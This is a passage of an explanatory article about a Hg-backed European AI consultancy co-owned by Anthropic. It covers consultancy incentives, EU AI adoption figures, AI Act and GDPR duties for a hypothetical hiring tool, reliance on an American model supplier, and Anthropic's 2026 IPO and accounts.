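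The established consultancies have their own ties to AI companies. Accenture signed with OpenAI and Anthropic eight days apart, and PwC uses both ChatGPT and Claude. KPMG has long-standing alliances with Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI has partnerships with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic also funds its partners, which gives them a reason to sell Claude.

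This reply is only partly convincing. A consultancy with three or four suppliers has less reason to favour any one of them than a firm that one supplier partly owns, but it may still prefer its suppliers' models to a free one that brings it no income. Consultancies are also biased towards larger projects. Greg Meyers, who heads technology at the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, objects that consulting partners have incentives to sell a client more every year at higher prices. A client that chooses Accenture over the European company to get neutral advice on models could therefore end up paying for a project it doesn't need.

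### Terms and evidence that would test the advice

A client can ask to see the models compared on its own past cases before it accepts a recommendation. Suppose the payroll-software company tests Claude and a small model on 5,000 old support questions. Claude answers 96% correctly and the small model 94%. Over 200,000 questions a year, Claude would make 8,000 mistakes and cost €240,000, while the small model would make 12,000 and cost €20,000. Claude would cost €220,000 more and avoid 4,000 mistakes, so it is worth the money only if each mistake costs the company more than €55. An honest adviser would show this calculation to the client, who knows what a mistake costs.

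The contract could require the consultancy to disclose any payment, discount or free engineering that depends on the use of Claude. It could also let the client withhold part of the fee until the system passes the same tests on a second supplier's model, which would show that the client can switch. A bonus based on savings would help only if it were calculated after subtracting the AI bill. Otherwise the consultancy could earn a bonus for an agent that saved €500,000 in wages but cost €600,000 in Claude usage.

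Over time, the European company could publish how often it recommended a competitor's model or no AI. A high share of recommendations for Claude would not prove bias, because businesses that already prefer Claude are more likely to hire the company. Projects where the client started with no preference would be better evidence, especially if Accenture or KPMG published the same figures for similar clients.

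## What European clients need and what they take on

HgT's announcement described a company that would take European clients from AI pilots to measurable results. Many businesses get stuck at the pilot stage, but most European businesses weren't using AI at all in 2025. A client that hires the company's engineers takes on legal duties for what they build and may come to depend on an American supplier.

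### How many European businesses use AI

In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten staff used AI, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The 2025 share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. The most common use was analysing written language, which 11.8% of businesses did. Eurostat counts any use, so an insurer whose staff summarise letters with AI is counted the same as one that runs agents in every department.

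Large companies are far more likely than small ones to use AI. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 26% of German businesses use it, the eighth-highest share in the EU. The figure is 23% for German businesses with 10 to 49 staff and 57% for much larger ones. Across the EU in 2024, 41.2% of businesses with 250 or more staff used AI, about three times the average, according to Eurostat figures quoted in Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*.

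Small businesses that make little use of AI don't necessarily need a consultancy. Suppose a firm spends €1.5 million a year on its 30 staff, and AI could save 5% of that, or €75,000. A €900,000 project like the one in the payroll example would take 12 years to pay for itself. A few Claude subscriptions would suit this firm better. The European company needs clients that are large enough to pay for custom work and have a problem that ready-made tools don't solve.

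### From pilots to profit

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, provides better evidence on what happens after a business starts using AI. It surveyed 1,719 people around the world in May and June. Of the organisations that used AI, 44% were expanding it across the business. The rest had got no further than a pilot, with 34% running pilots and 22% still experimenting.

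Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and tax). That share had barely changed in a year, although more organisations were using AI widely. Just 6% said AI accounted for at least 5% of EBIT and described its value as significant. These are respondents' own estimates from a global survey, so the European figures could differ.

Yet 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. Both answers can be true. If a support worker finishes an hour early each day, the company still pays the same salary, so its profit rises only if it uses the hour to serve more customers or hires fewer people. Either change means reorganising the work. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But that comparison rests on only 92 successful respondents,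 and a well-run company might redesign its work and earn more from AI without one causing the other.

Engineers who sit beside a client's staff are well placed to see how the work should change, but only the client's managers can decide to reduce a support team from 40 people to 24, as in the payroll example. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the McKinsey authors, says the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". If she is right, a determined manager would help many stalled pilots more than another engineer would.

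The survey's figures on company size are more encouraging for the European company. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share using AI agents widely rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. The smaller group includes companies with revenue in the hundreds of millions, which could afford the engineers and may well lack their own.

Software companies are a harder market. In technology companies, 41% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools, compared with 32% across all industries. Lieven Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, says many leaders used to assume they needed an outside partner to move quickly on AI, and now ask what they need to build the tools themselves. McKinsey sells outside help, so it has little reason to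 exaggerate this change.

Tinkoff and colleagues compare successful companies with the rest on 11 practices, such as measuring results and managing AI costs, but hiring outside help isn't one of them, so the comparison doesn't show whether outside engineers raise the chance of success. Comparing clients with non-clients would be misleading, because companies that can pay for a consultancy differ from those that can't. Ode could run a fairer test, since Blackstone's president says Ode has more demand than it can meet. If 60 suitable companies applied and Ode had room for 30, it could pick 30 at random and compare the two groups' profits a year later. The one Ode result with numbers, LogicGate's faster customer setup, has no such comparison.

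### Who answers for a hiring tool

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A company's duties depend on what the system does and on the company's role.

Suppose a company in Berlin sells recruitment software to employers. It hires the consultancy, whose engineers build a tool that uses Claude to read job applications and rank the candidates. The Berlin company sells the tool under its own name, and a logistics company in Hamburg buys it.

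This tool is almost certainly "high-risk", which carries the heaviest duties of any category the Act allows. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list tools that rank candidates or score their answers as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't change that. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision.

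A more limited tool could avoid most of the duties. The draft treats extracting facts from CVs and scheduling interviews as narrow or preparatory tasks, and programs that do them are exempt if the provider documents its reasoning and registers the system. A program that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job advertisement may be exempt, but one that determines which qualifications the job needs is not. The exemption also does not apply if the system profiles people.

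The Berlin company is the "provider", the role with the most duties. A provider is generally the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, so hiring outside engineers doesn't make them the provider. The Berlin company must manage the tool's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, declare that it does, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. Since the tool doesn't use biometrics, the company can do the assessment itself. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the documentation.

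The Hamburg company is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the tool. It has to tell candidates that it uses AI and assign competent people to oversee the tool.

The consultancy and Anthropic are suppliers to the provider. Under the amended Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The agreement matters most after the engineers leave. If they tested the tool on 5,000 old applications and took the results with them, the Berlin company would struggle to document the tool's accuracy. Data Protection Report warns that documentation is harder to write after development, so the contract should require the engineers to write it as they build.

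### When the roles change

A company can become a provider without writing any code. If a recruiter in Hamburg pastes 200 applications into an ordinary AI assistant and asks it to rank them, the employer has used a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. That can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that the Berlin company had months to prepare for. The employer also becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on the Berlin company's tool or substantially modifies it.

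In these cases the original provider no longer counts as the provider of the altered system, but it must still help the new provider by sharing documentation, explaining known faults and allowing technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The Berlin company, for example, might put this in the contract for its interview scheduler.

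The consultancy could become a provider too. If it built one hiring agent and sold it under its own name to ten software companies, it would take on the legal duties of the agent's provider, which stay with the client in a one-off project. Any of the ten companies that put its own brand on the agent would also become a provider.

### Which duties apply when

The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July and delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the affected uses. Other duties, including the transparency rules, kept their dates, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

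| Date | Rule | What it means for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned uses and AI training for staff | The tool may not read candidates' emotions from video interviews; both companies must help their staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency | A chatbot that questions candidates must tell them it is AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking AI-generated content, for systems sold before August 2026 | An older tool that writes messages to candidates may need to mark them as AI-generated; newer tools had no extra time |
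| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties | The Berlin company must meet the provider's duties and the Hamburg company the deployer's |

The amended Act also treats systems already on the market differently. If the Berlin company lawfully starts selling the tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties don't apply until it significantly changes the design. If it starts in January 2028, they apply from the first sale. This gives software companies a reason to launch early and then change the design as little as possible.

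AI tools rarely stay unchanged for long, however, because maintaining them includes moving to new models. The amended Act doesn't specify whether replacing one version of Claude with another is a significant change. A small update that leaves the rankings almost the same looks less likely to count as one than a new model that weighs experience differently. The Berlin company would be wise to prepare the full documentation anyway, since an upgrade could end its exemption.

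Even before 2027, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review any recommendation to rank, advance or reject a candidate before an employer acts on it. The candidate must also be told that AI was involved. Human review reduces the time the tool saves. If 300 people apply for a job and the tool picks 20, a recruiter who reads only those 20, at three minutes each, needs one hour. Reading the other 280 takes another 14 hours. A quick look at the tool's reasons might count as meaningful review for obvious mismatches, but approving 280 rejections with one click probably wouldn't.

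### Who controls the applicants' data

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has its own roles. A "controller" decides why and how an organisation uses personal data, and a "processor" handles the data for the controller. The Hamburg company is the controller of its applicants' data, because it chooses to collect applications and decides what to do with them. The Berlin company is normally its processor, and Anthropic works for the Berlin company as a further processor. The consultancy also becomes a further processor if its engineers can see real applications while they build or maintain the tool.

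Each processor needs a contract that limits what it may do with the data, and the Hamburg company must authorise any other processors the Berlin company brings in. If the Berlin company decides to use old applications from all its customers to improve its product, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal grounds. The same would apply to the consultancy if it reused the applications for another client.

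The GDPR also restricts important decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A recruiter who almost always follows a hiring tool's ranking could therefore put the employer in breach, even though the recruiter formally makes the choice.

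The Berlin company also needs to test whether the tool ranks applicants of Turkish origin lower. To do that, it must know which applicants those are, and the GDPR gives ethnic data special protection. The amended AI Act allows the provider to use such data for this test if made-up or anonymous records won't do. But the provider must not give "other parties" access, which on a strict reading could exclude outside engineers. To avoid this problem, the engineers could produce the rankings and the Berlin company's own staff could compare them with the ethnic data.

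### A client in London

Suppose a London software company orders the same tool and sells it only to employers hiring in Britain. The AI Act doesn't apply, so the company needs no CE mark or entry in the EU database. Britain kept the GDPR's definitions of controller and processor when it left the EU, so those roles are the same. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives British companies more freedom to let software make important decisions alone, as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to step in. Anthropic's policy still requires human review, so a company whose tool is built on Claude can't fully use that freedom.

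If the London company sold to an employer in Dublin, however, it would have the same provider's duties as the Berlin company, whether the engineers worked from the London or the Berlin hub. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market.

### Depending on an American supplier

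Both software companies would rely on Anthropic for the part of the tool that reads and ranks applications. Under its usage policy, Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation. A suspension would stop the tool for every employer that uses it, including those that followed the rules.

Anthropic can also change those rules. Its earlier *Usage policy update* limited the extra requirements for high-risk uses to consumer-facing products and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for such recommendations. A company that designed a hiring tool under the old exemption would have to add human review and tell candidates about the AI.

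The American government is another source of risk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, described the company's relationship with Washington in August as deeply strained, with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. An export restriction on Anthropic's models could cut off a recruitment tool in Berlin, and neither the client nor the consultancy would have any say in it. The blacklist wouldn't do this by itself, since it mainly concerns American military work.

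A client's bill can rise each year even if Anthropic doesn't raise its prices. Michael Chui, a senior fellow at McKinsey, says prices per token have fallen, but the number of tokens companies use has grown even faster. One in five respondents to the McKinsey survey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

A client can switch to another model, but switching costs money. Suppose the hiring tool handles a million applications a year, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,000 for each. At Claude Opus 5's list price, and treating a dollar as equal to a euro, that costs €75,000 a year. A competing model at half the price would save €37,500 a year. If paying engineers to rewrite the instructions and repeat the tests costs €50,000, the client recovers the cost in 16 months. If switching also means the tool loses the exemption older systems have from the high-risk duties, and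 the legal work costs another €50,000, recovering the cost takes two years and eight months. The exemption would then help keep the client with its first supplier.

### How a client can reduce the risk

Some clients will ask for European hosting, and the large cloud providers that resell Claude have data centres in the EU. Keeping applications there can simplify compliance with the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad. But Anthropic and the largest cloud providers are American companies, so a US government order could affect servers in the EU. European hosting therefore does much less to secure access to the model than to control where data is kept.

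A better protection is to prepare a second model from the start. The engineers can keep the instructions for Claude separate from the rest of the program and run the same test cases on both models. Suppose this adds €30,000 to the project, and the tool earns the Berlin company €1.5 million a year. Losing Claude for three months without a replacement would cost €375,000 in revenue, so the extra work pays for itself if the chance of such an interruption is above 8%. It also strengthens the client's position in price negotiations. The client may have to ask for this work, since Anthropic, which co-owns the consultancy, profits when clients stay with Claude.

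Preparing early can also help with the AI Act, under which a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the first assessment. A Berlin company that tested and documented both models at the start would have a good case for switching later without repeating the whole assessment.

The second model could be European, such as one from the French company Mistral. It could also be an open-weight model, which a client can download and run on its own servers or those of a European hosting company. Once the client has a copy, no supplier can switch it off or raise its price. The client still has to pay for the computers, which probably contain American chips, and for people to run them. A mid-sized business that hired outside engineers because it had none of its own would have to keep paying someone to do this work.

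Hg's companies already rely heavily on small and open-source models, which is evidence that this can work. But most of them are software companies with engineers on staff, and the simplest tasks are the easiest to move. Ranking job candidates is harder than sorting support emails, and mistakes deny applicants a fair chance at a job. The Berlin company would have to test the cheaper model on its own past applications and show that it ranks people as accurately and fairly as Claude.

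## Anthropic's share sale and what the consultancy adds to it

Anthropic agreed to back the European company while preparing its own IPO. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest IPO in history and during a fall in AI stocks. The consultancy had not opened by then, so investors could not have seen any income from it. Its main value to Anthropic would come later, if it persuaded clients to keep paying for Claude.

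### From slower growth to the listing

According to Stanciuc, the *Financial Times* reported in mid-October that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic's public filing of 26 October covered only the period to June, but an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from $11.56 billion in the second quarter. Revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

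Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames slower growth on disappointing Claude models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects it to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic was more cautious in the filing, warning, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates" (quoted in Prokerala, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026).

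American share indexes hit seven-month lows on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). Companies can usually raise both the price and the number of shares only when investors want more shares than are on offer.

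The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion, of which existing shareholders received about $1.9 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees. Goldman Sachs, an investor in Ode, was one of the two lead banks.

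Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They ended the day at just over $97, still 17% above the offer price, according to Stan. The gain lasted less than a week. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, connects the drop to the wider sell-off in AI stocks and to concern about valuations and infrastructure spending.

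On Friday 4 December the shares rose 10.98% to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The previous day's close must have been about $82.79, just below the offer price. A share price that can move 11% in a day is a poor measure of a consultancy that might add a few million dollars to revenue. The falls took no money from Anthropic, which had already received the proceeds.

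### Revenue, losses and computing bills

Anthropic began commercial sales in 2023 and had revenue of $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

The net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but most of it was not money Anthropic had spent. About $72.4 billion came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 and can exchange the loan for shares now worth $300, the company may have to record a $200 loss, even though it pays out nothing. Anthropic recorded this kind of loss because its valuation rose.

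The operating loss, which leaves out those changes, was $693 million for the half-year. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. Rijo attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

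Long-term contracts make computing cheaper, but Anthropic has to pay even if customers leave. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the first filing. A week later, Anthropic put its combined leases and purchase commitments at about $895.4 billion. The second figure covers more kinds of contract, so the two aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz had already estimated the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

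At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion in payments equals about 13 years of revenue. The payments are spread over about two decades, but some fall mostly in the early years. One equipment lease requires about $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year. The commitment to Google's cloud rose by $6.8 billion between the two filings, more than four times what Ode's backers have reportedly committed in total.

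Customers have promised much less in return. Usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue, and Franzen reports that much of Anthropic's revenue is not backed by long-term commitments. This 80% differs from the similar share of revenue that comes from businesses, because a business can pay by subscription and an individual programmer can pay by use.

Anthropic is protected by its existing customers' increased spending. It reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so on average a customer that spent $100,000 then spends $900,000 now. PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140% in June and called that conservative. But no customer can keep increasing its spending ninefold every year, and Anthropic's computing bills will continue after that growth slows.

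For Anthropic, the European company is a small attempt to deal with this mismatch by getting clients to use Claude in daily work they can't easily interrupt.

### How the stake could appear in the accounts

Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its reported $300 million commitment to Ode was about 0.2% of that, and its stake in the European company is probably smaller. Companies need to describe an investment separately only if it is large enough to matter to their shareholders. The accounts in the amended filing also cover events only up to 2 November, the day before Hg announced the European investment.

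Under American accounting rules, how Anthropic reports the consultancy's results depends mainly on how much power it has over the company. If Anthropic controls the consultancy, usually by holding more than half the votes, it adds all of the consultancy's revenue and costs to its own, which is called consolidation. If it has significant influence but not control, normally presumed when an investor holds between 20% and 50% of the votes, it uses the equity method and reports its share of the consultancy's profit or loss on a single line. With a smaller stake and no significant influence, Anthropic would record only changes in the value of that stake.

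Suppose the European company has revenue of €20 million and makes a loss of €2 million in its first full year.

| Anthropic's power | Stake in this example | Revenue added to Anthropic's accounts | Effect on Anthropic's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60% | €20 million | −€1.2 million, after the other owners bear €0.8 million |
| Significant influence | 30% | None | −€0.6 million |
| Neither | 10% | None | None, unless the value of the shares changes |

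Anthropic looks unlikely to control the consultancy, since Hg appears to be the main backer. Accounting rules can treat an investor as having control without a majority of votes if it directs the company's most important activities and bears much of the risk, but Hg's role makes that harder to argue here. The equity method is more plausible, and Anthropic might have to use it even with a stake below 20% if it has significant influence over the consultancy. Such influence can come from a board seat, from lending staff or from supplying technology that the company can't easily replace. A consultancy built on Claude may well depend on Anthropic's technology in this way.

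The same accounting question applies to Ode. Anthropic may own about 20% of Ode and also supplies it with engineers, so the equity method would be the natural choice. OpenAI has a majority stake in its Deployment Company and would normally consolidate it. OpenAI's margins would then reflect the cost of its engineers, while the cost of Ode's engineers would not affect Anthropic's margins. Investors comparing the two companies would need to allow for this difference.

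None of these methods changes how Anthropic records Claude usage. If a client pays Anthropic €240,000 a year to run a finished agent, the payment is ordinary Claude revenue whether Anthropic owns 60%, 10% or none of the consultancy. Shareholders could not tell from the accounts that the consultancy had brought in the client.

### Why usage could matter more than profit

The payroll project described earlier earned the consultancy €50,000 once, while the client pays €240,000 a year for Claude. The gap between Claude revenue and consulting fees grows as projects accumulate, because existing clients keep paying for Claude while the consultancy has to win new projects to earn more fees.

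To estimate roughly how this might develop, suppose the European company has 48 engineers in teams of four, each team finishes three projects a year, and every project is like the payroll one. Assume also that a dollar equals a euro, that Anthropic owns 30% of the company, and that it keeps 44% of Claude revenue as gross profit, the margin Harrison Rolfes estimated.

The 36 projects would earn the consultancy $1.8 million a year in profit, of which Anthropic's share is $540,000. Their clients would also spend $8.6 million a year on Claude. If every client stayed, 180 clients would be spending $43 million a year after five years, giving Anthropic $19 million in gross profit. Its share of the consultancy's profit would still be $540,000. Even if the clients moved 80% of their tokens to other models, Anthropic would keep $3.8 million a year in gross profit, seven times what it would receive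 from the consultancy.

These amounts are tiny compared with Anthropic's total revenue. The company took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the first year's $8.6 million of usage equals a little over an hour of revenue. The five-year figure is less than 0.1% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Adding 1% to annual revenue would take about 2,800 such clients, or 78 years of work by those 48 engineers.

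A few unusual clients could change the estimate. The European company plans to target software firms. If one of them sold a Claude agent to 4,000 businesses and each used $2,500 of Claude a year, it would spend $10 million a year, more than the 36 ordinary projects combined. Anthropic had only about 250 customers of that size at the end of September. This potential spending on Claude may be a better reason to choose software companies than the fees they pay.

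At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, the top of the range that Hedgeweek's *UK retail investors already own Anthropic, through investment trusts* gave before the listing. That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors pay that much because they expect revenue to grow very quickly. $8.6 million of extra usage would be worth about $190 million at the same multiple, but revenue from a support agent that answers the same number of questions each year won't grow much.

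### Wider sales or funded demand?

Stanciuc presents the European venture as another route to revenue while Anthropic spends heavily on data centres before its listing. The revenue argument is convincing, but the timing makes the link to the listing doubtful. The venture was due to open by the end of 2026 and the shares began trading on 19 November, so it could help the IPO only by making Anthropic's prospects sound better. Anthropic hardly used it for that, since it declined to comment in October and Hg made the November announcement. Its silence is weak evidence about its motives, however, because American rules restrict how a company may promote itself while selling shares.

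The consultancy would widen Anthropic's sales if it brought in clients that Anthropic would not otherwise reach. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, so its $300 million investment in Ode equals about 17 days of that spending. If the European company gets Claude into mid-sized businesses that have no AI engineers, a similar investment could be a cheap way to find customers. Unlike advertising, it would also give Anthropic shares that it could sell later.

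A sceptic can point out that this makes the cost of finding customers look lower than it is. Paying an outside consultancy $15 million to win clients would reduce Anthropic's operating profit by $15 million, while buying $15 million of shares in the consultancy would be recorded as an investment. Under the equity method, any losses would reach Anthropic's accounts gradually, usually below the operating-profit line. At this scale the difference doesn't matter to shareholders, but it would if Anthropic funded hundreds of such companies.

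The sceptic's more serious objection is that Anthropic might be funding its own sales. Suppose it invests $15 million in the European company, which then spends $3 million of its backers' money on Claude for free client pilots. Anthropic would record up to $3 million of revenue, though no client had paid anything. American accounting rules require a supplier to subtract payments to a customer from its revenue unless it receives something of equal value. Shares bought at a fair price generally count, so Anthropic might not have to subtract its investment.

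Funded pilots can still lead to real demand. If half the clients later pay for Claude themselves, the $3 million was effective marketing spending. If none do, the revenue disappears when the backers' money runs out. When clients pay their own Claude bills from the start, as in the payroll example, Anthropic's investment isn't funding the usage, even if it helped pay the engineers who built the system.

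Anthropic is the recipient in a much larger arrangement of this kind. The seven companies that bought $26.0 billion of shares alongside the IPO make chips or sell computing, and Anthropic spends most of its money on computing. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and resells Claude. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. That gives Anthropic a reason to want revenue for its own sake, but the consultancy's few million dollars would be very unlikely to decide whether it met a target.

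The $26.0 billion is more than 80 times Anthropic's reported commitment to Ode, so the chip and cloud deals give more reason to worry that AI companies are paying for one another's growth. Wider sales are the more plausible motive for the European company, because the investment is too small to raise Anthropic's reported revenue noticeably, however the money circulates. The concern about low margins is correct for the consultancy, but those margins would hardly affect Anthropic's results.

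### What disclosures would settle it

The most useful figure would be Claude revenue from the consultancy's clients, broken down by who paid and whether the client had used Claude before. Suppose this revenue is $10 million in the first year. If $8 million comes from independent businesses that are new to Claude and pay for it themselves, the venture has expanded Anthropic's sales. If the consultancy paid $6 million and another $3 million came from Hg companies that already used Claude, at most $1 million is new demand from paying clients.

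A second useful figure would be how much clients spend on Claude a year after the engineers leave. If they still spend as much without discounts or free credits, they probably find it worth the price. Anthropic would also need to disclose what it charges the European company for any engineers it lends. If it lends them free, the consultancy's profit will be overstated, and Anthropic will bear a cost not counted in its investment.

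Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company, due by the end of March 2027, may contain little about the consultancy. Listed companies have to disclose important dealings with businesses they have significant influence over, but a few million dollars is unlikely to count as important for Anthropic. They generally have to publish summary accounts for such a business only when it reaches about a tenth of their own assets or income.

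If the European consultancy registers in Britain, the public company register will list its shareholders and how many shares each holds, which would make it easier to judge whether Anthropic has control or only influence. The register won't show how much the consultancy's clients use Claude, so that information would have to come from Anthropic, the consultancy or the clients.
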